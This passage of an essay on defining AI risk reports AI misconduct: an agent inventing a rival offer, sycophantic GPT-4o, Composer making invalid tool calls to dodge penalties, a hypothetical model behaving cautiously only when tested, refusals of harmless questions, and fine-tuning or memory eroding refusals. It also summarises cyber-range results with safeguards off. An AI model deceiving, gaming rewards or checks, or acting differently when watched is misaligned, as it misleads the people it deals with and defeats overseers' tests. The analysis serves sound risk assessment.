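Several people contributed to this loss. The manager gave the instruction, the developer trained the model, the company let the agent send emails nobody had read, and the sawmill did not check the claim. Experiments could show how much some of these factors mattered. The company could repeat the negotiation 1,000 times with the original instruction and 1,000 times with "say only what is true" added. If the agent invented an offer 300 times in the first set and twice in the second, the wording of the instruction made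 a difference. But no experiment can show which contributor was "the" cause, because that depends on a rule, such as a legal test for superseding causes or the coding rules of a taxonomy that sorts risks by who caused them.

Whether anyone intended the deception depends partly on what "intended" means. The manager did not intend it. Chesterman holds that AI systems have no desires or values in any meaningful sense, and if intention requires them, the agent did not intend it either. Feng and colleagues use "intention" more broadly, for whatever prompts an action, so that the word can apply to machines. Under a broad definition, the agent's behaviour can help show whether it intended to deceive. The false claim looks like a means to an end if the agent invents rival offers only when a lower price is possible, but like a simple error if it invents them even when the price is fixed.

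The instruction was also incomplete. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the objective a developer specifies in training is usually only a proxy for what the developer wants. A manager's instruction can have the same weakness, since "cut costs" leaves out "without deceiving anyone". A human buyer would probably infer the missing condition, but an agent may not. METR (2026) found in tests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions in difficult tasks.

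Whether an event was foreseeable depends on how detailed the prediction has to be. Nobody could have predicted a false offer of €90 to this sawmill, but anyone who has haggled could predict that an agent told to cut costs might bluff. Foreseeability also depends on whose knowledge counts, because a developer who had seen false claims in testing could foresee more than a furniture maker who had not. The test records are a matter of fact, but anyone defining "foreseeable" has to choose the level of detail, whose knowledge counts and how probable the event must be.

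Whether to call the incident an accident also depends on the definition. It was one if an accident is any harm that no person intended, but it may not have been if an accident requires a malfunction, because the agent did pursue the goal it was given. An assessor can avoid this argument by adding "the agent deceives a supplier to meet a target" to the list of scenarios. Suppose tests find one such deception in every 10,000 negotiations, and the company's agent conducts 50,000 a year. The company should expect about five deceptions a year, which would cost suppliers a total of €200,000 if each did as much damage as the one at the sawmill.

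The risk now has a clear definition, but the estimate assumes the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed. The figure of one in 10,000 could therefore be much too low, even if the testers were careful.

### Employees, animals and companies

A human buyer could have told the sawmill the same lie. Employees, dogs and companies all do things nobody ordered, and the law has ways to deal with this. Employers are often liable for what their staff do at work, even if they didn't order it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers a valuable framework for AI agents. It already has rules about how far an agent's authority extends, what loyalty the agent owes and when the agent may delegate.

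Scherer himself thought effective regulation was possible. He proposed that an official agency certify AI systems as safe. The makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, which does not require the victim to prove fault. If the furniture maker's agent were uncertified, the sawmill could claim its €40,000 without showing that anyone should have foreseen the false offer, and the court could decide who pays without deciding who was to blame.

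The comparison with employees and animals shows that a risk can be meaningful even when its source acts on its own. The comparison is less useful for estimating the risk from AI, because insurers have long records of dishonest employees and dogs that bite, but very few of AI purchasing agents. Employees also have reasons to behave that may not apply to software, such as the fear of losing their jobs or going to prison. Companies are a closer match because they are not human either, but Chesterman points out that humans create them and oversee their daily conduct to varying degrees.

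Agents built on one model are also prone to common mode failures, in which they all fail in the same way at about the same time. Human buyers at different companies are very unlikely to start telling the same lie in the same week. An insurer that priced the agents like human buyers would therefore badly underestimate the chance of paying all the claims at once.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that greater capability does not inevitably lead to autonomy. Developers can decide how often an agent must consult its user without changing its model, tools or surroundings. They also propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" that describe how an agent behaves. On this view, the furniture maker can fix its problem simply by having the manager approve every email before the agent sends it.

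Such limits were common in early 2026. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls, individual actions such as running code or sending a message. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible. But the company used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions, and could not always tell whether they were real or part of a test.

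People also tend to loosen the limits as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent, because they interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch and step in when necessary instead of approving every step. However, human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

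Approving every email would take the manager more than 4,000 hours a year, or over two full-time jobs, if each of the 50,000 negotiations involved ten emails and each email took 30 seconds to check. Even then, a manager who read that a rival had offered €90 could not tell that the claim was false without contacting the rival. Chesterman warns that when people routinely approve a computer's decisions, they quickly start rubber-stamping them.

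A stricter limit would work better, such as allowing the agent to send only a form with a price, a quantity and a delivery date. The agent couldn't invent a rival's offer, but it also couldn't make honest arguments that might persuade the sawmill to lower its price. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a general trade-off in which greater autonomy saves human effort only by reducing human direction or oversight. If the company lets the agent write freely, an assessor can't rely on the level of autonomy given in the product's description. The assessor would have to find out which emails the manager actually reads, and how carefully.

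## Systems that change after release

The fourth premise of the case against a precise definition is that a general-purpose AI can change after release, so every entry on the list of its risks goes out of date. Even if an assessor finds out which emails the manager reads, the assessment covers the timber-buying agent only as it was that month. By the next month, the developer may have replaced the agent's model, or the agent may have collected notes on which sawmills give in under pressure. In practice, some kinds of change undermine an old assessment much more than others.

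| What changes | Who decides | Who can see it | Does the old assessment still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ships a new version | The developer | Customers, if the developer tells them | Only if new tests confirm it |
| Someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further) | Whoever does the training | That company, but often not the original developer | Not reliably, even if the new training data look harmless |
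| Memory, tools or instructions change | The developer, the customer or the agent itself | Anyone with access to the text and settings | For the model, but perhaps not for the system |
| The weights update from use | The developer sets the rules, and users supply the lessons | The developer, who can tell that the weights moved but not easily what the model learned | Less with every update |
| The world around the system changes | Nobody in particular | Anyone who studies how people use the system | For what the system can do, but not for who is exposed |

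### A new version that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

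OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that the company began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and finished rolling out on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An assessor who tested the changes one at a time could have approved all of them.

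The combined update also did well in tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a school that had assessed ChatGPT's risks would have had no reason to reassess them.

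OpenAI noted that people were also using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. An overly agreeable answer could do far more harm to someone who wants to stop taking their medication than to someone planning a holiday. Even if an assessment made at GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 was right about the model, its estimate of the risk could therefore have been out of date.

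### Further training, memory and instructions

Companies often retrain models that other companies have released. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2.5 therefore covered a different model from the one Cursor's customers use. Fine-tuning can also require few resources. In a popular technique called low-rank adaptation, a company leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional set. That set takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*.

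A company can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data had this effect, and suggests that fine-tuning itself is part of the problem.

A system's behaviour can also change a great deal while its weights stay fixed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent three rounds of programming tasks and had it distil strategies from its experience. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before this, but only 54.4% when given the strategies. The share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so in about a quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded.

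In another experiment, the researchers wrote the memories themselves, creating 40 cases in which an agent could see which actions had earned good feedback. In one case, a user had been shot, and a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breaths. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, chose actions that had worked before but harmed the interests of users or others. This shows how easily memory can mislead a model, but because the researchers chose the memories, the figure doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary use.

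Outsiders may be unable to see this kind of change. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic comments. The company blamed Grok's standing instructions, which included a line telling it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI publishes Grok's instructions, but the blogger Simon Willison found that this line appeared nowhere in the published history.

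### Learning from use in real products

In continual learning, an AI system's experience while in use makes lasting changes to it. A simple form is an agent keeping notes, which people can read and delete. Updates to the weights are usually harder to interpret. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, describes the risks as much more severe when updates are hard to interpret and can take a system arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined.

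The law professor Wilf-Townsend reported in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that learns from everyday use. But Cursor was already updating Tab, a narrower coding model, several times a day.

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if performance has not dropped significantly. It can do this as often as every five hours.

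Some narrower systems update even faster. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model that learns from a stream of user actions and sends new weights to the live service every 10 minutes. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a model that predicts how fast computing jobs will run on different hardware. Its operators retrain it every night on the last 30 days of jobs.

By late 2026, some commercial products, including a coding agent, routinely learned from use. For general-purpose models, this was still largely a research goal. In October 2026, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduced Oak Lab, which the two researchers had founded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

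The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a model learned before. Researchers disagree about how close a solution is. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought a much-praised method from Google probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

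### How learning can undo safety training

A model that can forget old skills can also forget its safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators ask CodeBot for malware and it refuses. After release, its weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot's refusals and its programming skill depend on the same weights, so an update meant to improve one can damage the other.

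Suppose security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them, although nobody intended this. The Initiative calls this change "capability drift".

CodeBot may also become more likely to help with dangerous requests. When it refuses, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If training rewards satisfied users, thousands of these conversations train it to refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it. It may also learn to be more cautious when a request resembles a test, and later tests would then miss the change.

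Experiments support parts of this account. Shao and colleagues trained two small models for 200 steps on coding problems the models had set for themselves. Safety, measured every ten steps, tended to fall as training went on. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) introduces a method for training a model on users' follow-up messages. The paper warns that users may reward answers that break the model's rules, and that the method cannot by itself distinguish harmless signals from hostile ones.

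Composer learned two bad behaviors from live use. It often has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the first behavior by counting invalid calls as failures. It noticed the second through monitoring and changed the rewards.

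Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use than in a simulation, because real users want to get things done. This is plausible for a coding agent that stops editing code, but much less so for a model that stops refusing harmful requests, because someone who asks for malware and receives it has no reason to complain. Users are also unlikely to report a fault they enjoy, as OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o suggests.

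### A small drift every week

Suppose that, at release, a coding assistant complies with 0.1% of harmful requests. It receives 10,000 such requests a week, and an update at the start of each week multiplies its compliance rate by 1.05. After *n* updates the rate is 0.1% × 1.05ⁿ.

| Week | Rate of harmful compliance | Expected harmful answers that week |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 0.100% | 10 |
| 1 | 0.105% | 10.5 |
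| 4 | 0.122% | 12 |
| 15 | 0.208% | 21 |
| 26 | 0.356% | 36 |
| 52 | 1.264% | 126 |

The rate has doubled by week 15 and is more than twelve times its release level by the end of the year. The original assessment predicts 520 harmful answers over the year, but the assistant gives about 2,445.

Each update looks small on its own. If the developer tests every version with 10,000 harmful requests, it should expect 10 failures from the original and 10 or 11 from the first update. Chance alone often moves a count of 10 up or down by about three, so the developer could not tell the two versions apart.

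The example assumes that every update changes the rate in the same direction. If half the updates multiplied the rate by 1.05 and half divided it by 1.05, the rate would end the year where it began. Real models do fluctuate like this. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that scores on a quick 19-point test went up and down between versions saved close together in training. But updates that reward user satisfaction may push in the same direction every week, and the decline in the self-training experiment was cumulative.

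### Limits on drift, update logs and repeated tests

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a limit on drift, among other remedies. Developers would have to reassess a system once it had moved too far from the version that evaluators examined. In the example above, the result depends on which versions the developer compares. If the rule allowed the rate to rise by up to 10% from one version to the next, the developer would never have to reassess the system. If the rule instead allowed the rate to rise to no more than double that of the original version, the developer would have to reassess the system in week 15. Either rule works only for harms that somebody measures, and in April 2025 OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy.

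Update logs record what a system has learned, so that investigators can later work out how its behaviour changed. They help explain accidents but do little to prevent them. Logs may also be kept only temporarily. The operators of the hardware-prediction model save every night's version but keep each one for a limited time, after which nobody can use it to reproduce an old result.

Another proposal is to separate the parts of a system that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn, which might stop new learning from overwriting refusals. This separation would not have been enough for the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested, whose refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points even though its weights had not changed.

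Repeated testing is the most direct remedy, and Cursor tests every new version of Composer. But tests quick enough to run on every version can miss rare harms. A 19-point test would almost certainly miss a harm that occurs in one in a thousand requests. Agents with long memories are even harder to test, because testers would have to simulate months of realistic experience or keep testing the agent while people use it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that either option would be expensive.

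Tests can also become training data, so a model whose weights update during testing may learn to pass tests without becoming safer. Sona's developers deal with a related problem by excluding traffic from models under evaluation before they train the live one. A coding assistant's developer could likewise exclude test sessions, but it would need to know which sessions were tests, so independent evaluators could no longer test the system unannounced.

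The Initiative also hopes that researchers will learn to inspect a model's internal workings after each update to check whether the mechanisms behind its refusals are still there. This might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes, but the Initiative acknowledged in January 2026 that the necessary tools did not yet exist.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators have to decide when a changed product needs a new assessment. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, which checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Second, the change affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose for which it was assessed.

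This definition suits a company that replaces one version with another, but it is harder to apply to gradual learning. Each weekly update in the drift example might leave compliance unaffected, so a regulator who judged the updates one at a time could go a year without finding a substantial modification. A provider might also list "learns from its users" as a planned change, although nobody could know in advance what users would teach the system.

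The definition also does not cover changes in the world. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so it stays the same when people begin asking a chatbot for personal advice. Post-market monitoring is more likely to catch such a shift, because it involves collecting and reviewing experience from actual use.

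The US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes to medical devices before they are made. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application for each one.

Such a plan works well for a narrow product. The maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still found 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of images. The developer of a general-purpose model can't describe future changes so precisely. It could instead ask a regulator to approve a procedure for releasing any update that passes certain tests, but the tests may leave something out. The GPT-4o update did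 well in OpenAI's tests, and a plan based on them would probably have allowed it.

### Liability for changes made by users

Wilf-Townsend asks who should be liable when a model begins to discriminate illegally after its release. In the example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent then uses it for months. The model learns from this use and begins to discriminate illegally against clients, although the agent never intended it to.

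The agent's use caused the change, but the agent may be far less able to understand or prevent it than the developer. The software company could also be held responsible, because it chose to adapt a general tool to an industry with its own risks. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong case for holding users responsible when they deliberately modify a model to do something illegal. Even then, they may be hard to catch or unable to pay.

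If each version had been saved, an investigator could run the same insurance applications through the developer's model, the software company's version and the agent's version to see where the discrimination began. But as with the timber agent's false offer, the facts would not settle who should pay.

AI laboratories are convenient to regulate because they both understand their models and control them. Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning could change this, since users would shape models that they know little about. There might eventually be at least as many models as users. Rules that select models by the computing power used in training would miss abilities gained later, as would audits before release. Continuously monitoring individual users' versions could seriously invade people's privacy, but regulators could instead control how developers allow their models to change.

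### Whether the problem is only bookkeeping

Most AI models are still fixed between updates, and even Composer is a series of fixed versions that Cursor tests before release. An assessor could attach a version and a date to every statement of risk, so the problem can seem to be only a matter of keeping good records. Bridges also change after they open, and engineers deal with corrosion by inspecting them regularly.

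AI risk is still a meaningful term when systems change after release, because it can refer to a specific system at a specific time, as in "the risk of GPT-4o as people used it on 26 April 2025". Some entries on a list of possible harms also remain valid when a system changes. For example, "the assistant helps someone write malware" stays on CodeBot's list throughout, and only its probability needs revising.

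Records alone are not enough to estimate that probability. OpenAI knew which version of GPT-4o it had released, but did not know that the version was sycophantic. Frequent updates also leave less time to find such problems. A company that released a new version every five hours would release about 1,750 a year, including about 67 during a two-week outside review of a single version.

Version numbers are even less informative when the change is in an agent's memory. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter, Interconnects, that developers can get something indistinguishable from human learning by continuing to scale up today's systems. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better use of memory will become quite useful in 2026 and 2027. If both are right, millions of people could use the same fixed model while each person's copy behaves differently because of what it remembers.

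Memories stored as plain text are easier to inspect than weights, but an inspector has to recognise which memories are dangerous. The coding agent whose refusals fell by nearly half had been storing strategies for solving programming problems, and someone checking those strategies for harmful content might have approved every one.

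## Not knowing how capable AI is or could become

The fifth premise of the case against a precise definition is that nobody knows how capable general-purpose AI is or could become, so the severity of its harms has no agreed upper bound. Developers find out what a system can do mainly by testing it, since inspection can miss so much. Better tests can show what a particular model can do today, but they reveal much less about how capable AI could become, because that depends on systems nobody has built.

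### Why a failed test proves little

If a model solves a problem in a test, it can solve that problem, at least under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reports that one of OpenAI's models answered 17.7% of a set of arithmetic problems correctly, and 78.7% when the researchers added the words "Let's think step by step". The model's weights were the same in both cases.

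Capability tests give a lower bound on what a model can do. Better instructions or access to tools may reveal more. A model that miscounts the words in a long document may count them correctly once it can run a short program.

Giving a model more computing time can also reveal more of what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how far models got in a simulated cyberattack as they processed more tokens (small units of text). In its chart, reproduced by The Decoder, older models such as GPT-4o stopped improving early. The newest models of spring 2026 were still improving steeply beyond a million tokens, so a test that stopped there would have missed part of their ability.

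High benchmark scores can also mislead, because they may overstate how well a model would do the job that the test is supposed to represent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on these tests.

### Sudden jumps in ability

Underestimating today's models matters more if abilities can appear suddenly, because testers have less time to notice them. Wei, Tay and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some do. They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion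 weights, when their scores jumped.

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. As a model gets steadily better at each digit, its chance of getting them all right stays low for a long time and then rises quickly. The same happens with any task that requires many steps to go right. The figures below assume the steps are equally hard and independent.

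| Success rate on each step | All 5 steps right | All 32 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 33% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 97% | 86% | 38% |
| 99% | 95% | 72% |

Schaeffer and colleagues examined emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, in a large collection of tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under just two scoring methods. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, scores rose steadily instead of jumping.

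This explains many of the jumps but does not make them harmless. For some risks, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. For example, a burglar who gets through only 31 of the 32 locked doors in his way steals nothing. A smoother measure can give advance warning, but only if testers choose it before the ability appears.

AISI had such a measure for The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take security professionals about 20 hours. In tests published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and its Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, although its average number of steps was little more than a third higher than Opus 4.6's.

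### Good at hard tasks, unreliable at easy ones

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in groups of four, changing details such as names or the layout of a picture within each group but keeping the logic the same. Each model answered every question six times, without search or other tools.

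The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated a stricter score: how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this score.

If mistakes were spread at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers out of 16 only about 61% of the time. The leading models did better because their mistakes were concentrated in particular questions. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, including at least one model from each of the three companies whose models took part. That question accounted for 78 of the group's 89 wrong answers. Switching to another company's model therefore does not always protect against failures that models share.

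These percentages do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People who tried the original question in each group averaged 91%, so on a single try the best models beat a typical person. But people did best on questions about pictures and worst on arithmetic and logic, while models did the reverse. A manager who sees an AI solve a difficult equation therefore can't assume, as they could with a human colleague, that it can count the cups on a table.

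Scores also depended on how much reasoning testers allowed. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1% on the strict measure at a low setting and 80.5% at a high one. Its chance of giving at least one correct answer in each group was close to 100% at both settings, so extra reasoning made it more consistent without revealing new abilities. Some low scores reflected a model's propensity (what it tends to do) rather than its capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless. Without the refusals, its strict score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

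The business professor Ethan Mollick calls this uneven mix of abilities "jagged." In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thought its remaining weaknesses were no longer simple errors and so were harder to describe. But Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that Fable 5.2 still makes simple errors, at least with pictures. It scored 93.4% on a single try and 73.7% on the strict measure.

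### Why an overall score can mislead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Which model was more capable therefore depended on which abilities were measured.

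The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same on the index. But when Epoch tested them on tasks from its own work, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65% (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Hong and her co-authors had explained in October that such a score is the share of items on a marking scheme that a model satisfies. A model that scores 65% is not necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job, because it may satisfy the easy items and miss the hard ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, although the limit had caused them.

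The tasks in such a test also change. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Removing easy tasks keeps the test difficult, but the score then leaves out some of the work that AI can already do.

### The best attempt and the worst

Even an accurate measure of a model's average performance may be the wrong figure for assessing risk. Misuse depends on the best a model can do, because a criminal only needs one attempt to work. If a model succeeds at some kind of fraud 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 83%.

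The risk from malfunctions depends on a model's worst outputs. Suppose a hospital uses a model that transcribes 99.9% of prescriptions correctly. Over 1,000 prescriptions, it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake, and a single mistake could kill a patient. A model can be too unreliable for a hospital to use and still be good enough for a criminal.

This division has exceptions. Repeated attempts can carry risks, since a failed break-in may alert the people defending a network. A malfunction can also be worse in a more capable system. If a weak agent misreads an instruction and tries to order the wrong timber, a spending limit may block the order. A stronger agent making the same mistake might find a way around the limit.

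### A cyber test that fell sooner than expected

AISI has tested AI's hacking abilities since 2023 and has steadily made its tests harder to keep up with AI's progress, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In its most demanding tests, a model tries to take over a simulated computer network, called a cyber range. The table gives the main results AISI published between April and December 2026.

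| Published | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy, a company with stronger security | None |
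| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported the May results, which came only a month after Mythos Preview's launch. AISI then built harder networks. It had planted a weak path for models to find in earlier ones, but Zero Energy had none. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took less than about 15 hours, and the median cost was $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

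The test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear that the results do not reflect what members of the public can do with the models, because AISI switched off their cyber safeguards. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team could be much harder to break into.

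Even so, the results don't show the upper limit of what the models can do. A model that succeeds in all 12 runs might have only just managed it, or might have been able to break into a far more secure network. In its December blog post on the results, AISI describes a rapid advance since April. But finding the limits of the two models' abilities will require a harder test, and the next generation of models may pass that one too.

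### Whether AI has an upper limit

In 2017, researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, drew up 23 principles for AI. One is that, because there is no consensus, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". This is a warning against plans that work only if AI stops improving at a particular level, not a claim that AI has no limit.

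In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the limits on AI's capabilities are very high. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while the computer processors of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. The skull limits the size of a brain, but a computer can be as large as a warehouse. Developers can also copy a trained system quickly, whereas every new surgeon needs years of training.

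These differences are good evidence that human ability is not a natural ceiling. Mathematics provides more evidence. Kelly and colleagues cite computer-checked work by AI on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, two of the field's hardest problems. But a faster processor does not make every problem easier. If a drug trial has to follow patients for ten years, a system that thinks a million times faster than a doctor still has to wait for most of the results.

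Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who argued that safety depends on how people use a model, developed this kind of objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. Humans became powerful mainly through technology, not by evolving better brains, and people can use AI to increase their power further. New technologies also take time to have large effects, because organisations have to change how they work.

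Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where computers far outperform people. They predict, for example, that AI will not be much better than trained humans at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. If chance events in the last week decide an election, no forecaster, however intelligent, can be certain of the result before they happen.

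Their argument works best for tasks that depend on physical equipment, slow experiments or other people's cooperation. It is weaker for computer networks, where a capable agent can act directly and within hours. Defenders can also use AI, so greater ability does not automatically give attackers more power. Still, to judge how severe a harm could be, an assessor has to know what a system's abilities would let it do in a particular setting, which an intelligence test does not measure.

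### Two forecasts from November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

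Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil forecast slower progress in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil saw about a 20% chance that AI would improve so rapidly before 2029 that it became better than any human expert. He thought full automation was equally likely to come before or after 2040.

The two forecasts are partly about different events. AI could match the best experts in every field by 2030 while full automation took another ten years, perhaps because companies were slow to adopt AI or robots remained expensive. Both forecasts are also about when AI will reach a certain level, not the highest level it could reach. Even if Patel and Erdil agreed on every date up to 2040, they could still disagree about what AI could do in 2050.

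### When the least known number decides

Uncertainty about future abilities matters because rare, extreme harms can dominate an estimate of risk. Suppose an assessor has to rank two AI systems. System A causes 100 units of ordinary harm a year and might also cause an extreme harm of one million units. System B causes 2,000 units of ordinary harm a year and cannot cause the extreme harm.

| Yearly chance that A causes the extreme harm | Expected harm from A | Expected harm from B | Riskier system |
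|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,000 | B |
| 0.1% | 1,100 | 2,000 | B |
| 1% | 10,100 | 2,000 | A |

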